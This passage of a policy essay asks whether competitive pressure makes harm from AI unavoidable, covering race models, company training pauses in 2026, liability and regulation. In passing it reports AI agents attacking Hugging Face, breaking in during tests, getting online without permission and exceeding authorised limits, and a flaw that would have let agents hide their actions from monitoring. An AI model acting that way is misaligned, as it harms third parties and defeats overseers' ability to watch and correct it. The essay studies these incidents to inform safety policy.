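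Regulators will then have to decide how to test whether oversight works, which is the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A checklist can cheaply confirm that a system has a stop button and that its operators have been trained. An experiment like the one with the dangerous commands would show how often operators stop a harmful action, but it would cost more, and a company would need to repeat it when the system or its use changed. Mistakes planted to test operators also have to be fairly rare. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if designers make it fail more often to keep them alert.

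## Will competition leave room for careful deployment?

Good oversight takes time and money. A firm that holds payments to new suppliers for three days and tests whether its reviewers stop dangerous commands may lose business to a rival that does neither. If most firms respond by skipping such precautions, serious harm could be unavoidable in practice, even though every safeguard would work if used. Whether harm is inevitable in this third sense depends on what companies and governments gain by being careful.

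### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could erode safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

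Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer safety precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

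*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or when *s* reaches its maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With five teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A team that cut its safety level to 0.39 would gain 0.002 from winning more often and lose 0.002 from the extra danger, so it has no reason to change its level. All five would be better off if everyone chose complete safety, but then each could gain by lowering its own level.

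If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, again up to 1, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. The chance of disaster is

- 1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* is less than *k*;
- *k*^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. That is as careful as it can be without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it. The chance of disaster is

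- 1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *e*;
- the same expression plus (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) otherwise.

With *µ* = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
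| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater hostility makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

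More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capability, their own or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about who is ahead, and a report that an agent deleted a database reveals little about that, so this finding is not an argument against publishing accidents.

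The model leaves out much of what could make firms careful. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and safety always slows a team down. Each team makes only one decision, so nobody can learn from a small accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts every firm equally. Ordinary accidents often hurt customers or strangers instead, so a firm has less reason to be careful than in the model. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas in reality any of thousands of firms can do serious harm with an agent.

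Some of the model's logic appears in human behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two people raced each other. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player forward faster, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind were more likely to make unsafe moves. A laboratory game cannot show how a company with lawyers and shareholders would behave, but the result suggests that a firm's position in the race affects how cautious it is.

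### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the best evidence of competitive pressure came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case in which all developers know each other's capabilities, where the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, so it had more reason than most companies to keep the pledge.

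Yet later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work that they could have continued.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A stage of training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders and its riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Its models' break-ins during tests |
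| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A model that got online without permission |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced at the time | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, November | The first main stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

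The Wall Street Journal reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the rest of the evidence comes mainly from the companies' own announcements. A company that cared only about winning would not have made these decisions unless it expected the alternative to be worse for it. But four of the five decisions followed an accident or a failed test, and the training delays lasted weeks. The decisions show that companies will pause briefly after a scare, which is much easier than staying behind a rival for a year.

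OpenAI's September pause ended 11 days after the incident that prompted it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The pause led to repairs, but nobody outside the company could confirm that they were sufficient.

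Pressure to slow down also came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which probably cost him money. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

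Both men went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

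Anthropic's waiting period is shorter than the one its chief executive wants the law to require of every company. He proposes a minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The race model would lead us to expect this difference, since a company can more easily accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

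The November delay is also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time. But the company announced the delay 11 days after it listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, when new investors might have wanted it to move faster. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security. Anthropic must decide in January whether to extend the delay, and its decision will make it clearer whether this restraint will last.

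### Can one careful company make a difference?

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a newer race model of what happens if one company slows down alone. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower capability research gives safety research more time. A catastrophe caused by any company would destroy what all three have built, but each counts only its own share of that loss and keeps all the benefit of developing more capable AI sooner.

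Gan assumes that the three companies race by devoting 50% of their computing power to this research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule binds all three to the same low share, the chance falls to 6%. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule does.

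The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the companies choose the assumed 50%. Neither number is a forecast, so the model is not evidence that real companies race that hard. It also leaves out revenue from customers, who might reward a careful company. The model is more useful for its qualitative result that one company's caution may remove only a small part of the danger, even when it does not make rivals speed up.

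Competition between governments could add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and money for safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation harder. It suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

Supporters of racing to AGI often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that governments may overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. If they are right, racing is not in a government's own interest. Careless development may then depend partly on a mistake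 that evidence could correct, which would make harm less inevitable.

### Making carelessness expensive

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, which can give it a reason to deploy carefully even if it isn't public-spirited. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm £40,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance that its agent will cause strangers a £5 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents £75,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. But if the victims could trace the loss to the firm and win compensation only half the time, the safeguard would save the firm an average of just £37,500 a year, and a firm that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

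Independent audits and incident reports can help because they make harm easier to trace. If they raised the victims' chance of success to 80%, the safeguard would save the firm £60,000 and be worth buying. An audit can also find a missing safeguard before anyone gets hurt, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Incident reports let other firms learn from an accident, but a company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that stays silent. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage if somebody checks for missing reports.

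Liability works poorly when the damage is more than the firm can pay. If the firm in the example had only £1 million, it would count at most £15,000 of the safeguard's benefit, even if victims always won their cases. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk well enough to charge careless firms more. No company or insurer could pay for a catastrophe, and there might be no court left to order payment.

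Current laws rely more on disclosure and fines than on compensation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, separate from its Article 14 duties on human oversight. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

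New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic raised about 27,000 times the larger sum when it listed its shares, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to change its plans. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that used the company's reports as evidence, could cost it far more. The European fine, by contrast, increases with the company's size.

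The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An order in June had already moved in that direction by asking for a month of access to advanced models before their release, after a draft had proposed 90 days, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026).

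The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met some of these deadlines, but the accord has no penalties, and each company hires its own auditor.

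Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the companies give up some of the extra safety to develop AI faster. The accord might still reduce ordinary accidents, which depend less on the speed of research than on whether someone is monitoring an agent.

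Amodei now wants mandatory rules for the largest developers. His November proposals include testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, regulators with the power to block a dangerous model, and access for outside evaluators similar to an employee's. He also opposes exempting companies from civil liability. Such rules would reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it is more careful than its competitors, though a company already investing heavily in safety would probably find them easier to meet than its rivals would.

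### What the market already rewards

Carelessness is often unprofitable, which weakens the argument that harm is unavoidable under present incentives. When an agent deletes a firm's records or emails a customer somebody else's bill, the firm suffers too, and it can change the agent's permissions or switch suppliers. Replit and Amazon both tightened their safeguards after the incidents with their agents, without waiting for a new AI law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to prevent most accidents.

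Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal and makes his company look good, but he describes a reward for caution that the race models do not include.

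Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects. He objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages others to do the same, and he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. Both points are compatible with the evidence from ordinary deployment. Customers can reward reliability only if they can observe it, and they learn about an agent's everyday mistakes much sooner than about a flaw that appears once in ten million tasks. Markets also do little to protect those who aren't customers, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

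The pressures on a deployer depend on who would suffer from a mistake and how soon anyone would notice. A firm has good reason to limit an agent that could empty the firm's bank account, but less reason to limit one whose mistakes harm strangers who cannot trace them to their source. Under present incentives, serious harm is therefore hard to avoid in some markets and much easier to avoid in others.

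Restrictions can also lead to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A rule that replaced 100 million miles of driverless travel with human driving would therefore lead to about 310 more such crashes. Amodei makes a similar argument about medicine, writing that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a system does harm whenever the system would have prevented more harm than it caused, but it is usually impossible to identify the people it would have saved.

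Rules that add the same cost to every agent would balance these harms poorly, because they would burden the office manager's billing agent as much as one that controls a power station. They could also drive small developers out of business. Having fewer competitors is usually an advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the model does not cover what happens after the race, when thousands of firms might depend on the same surviving AI system and be exposed to the same flaws.
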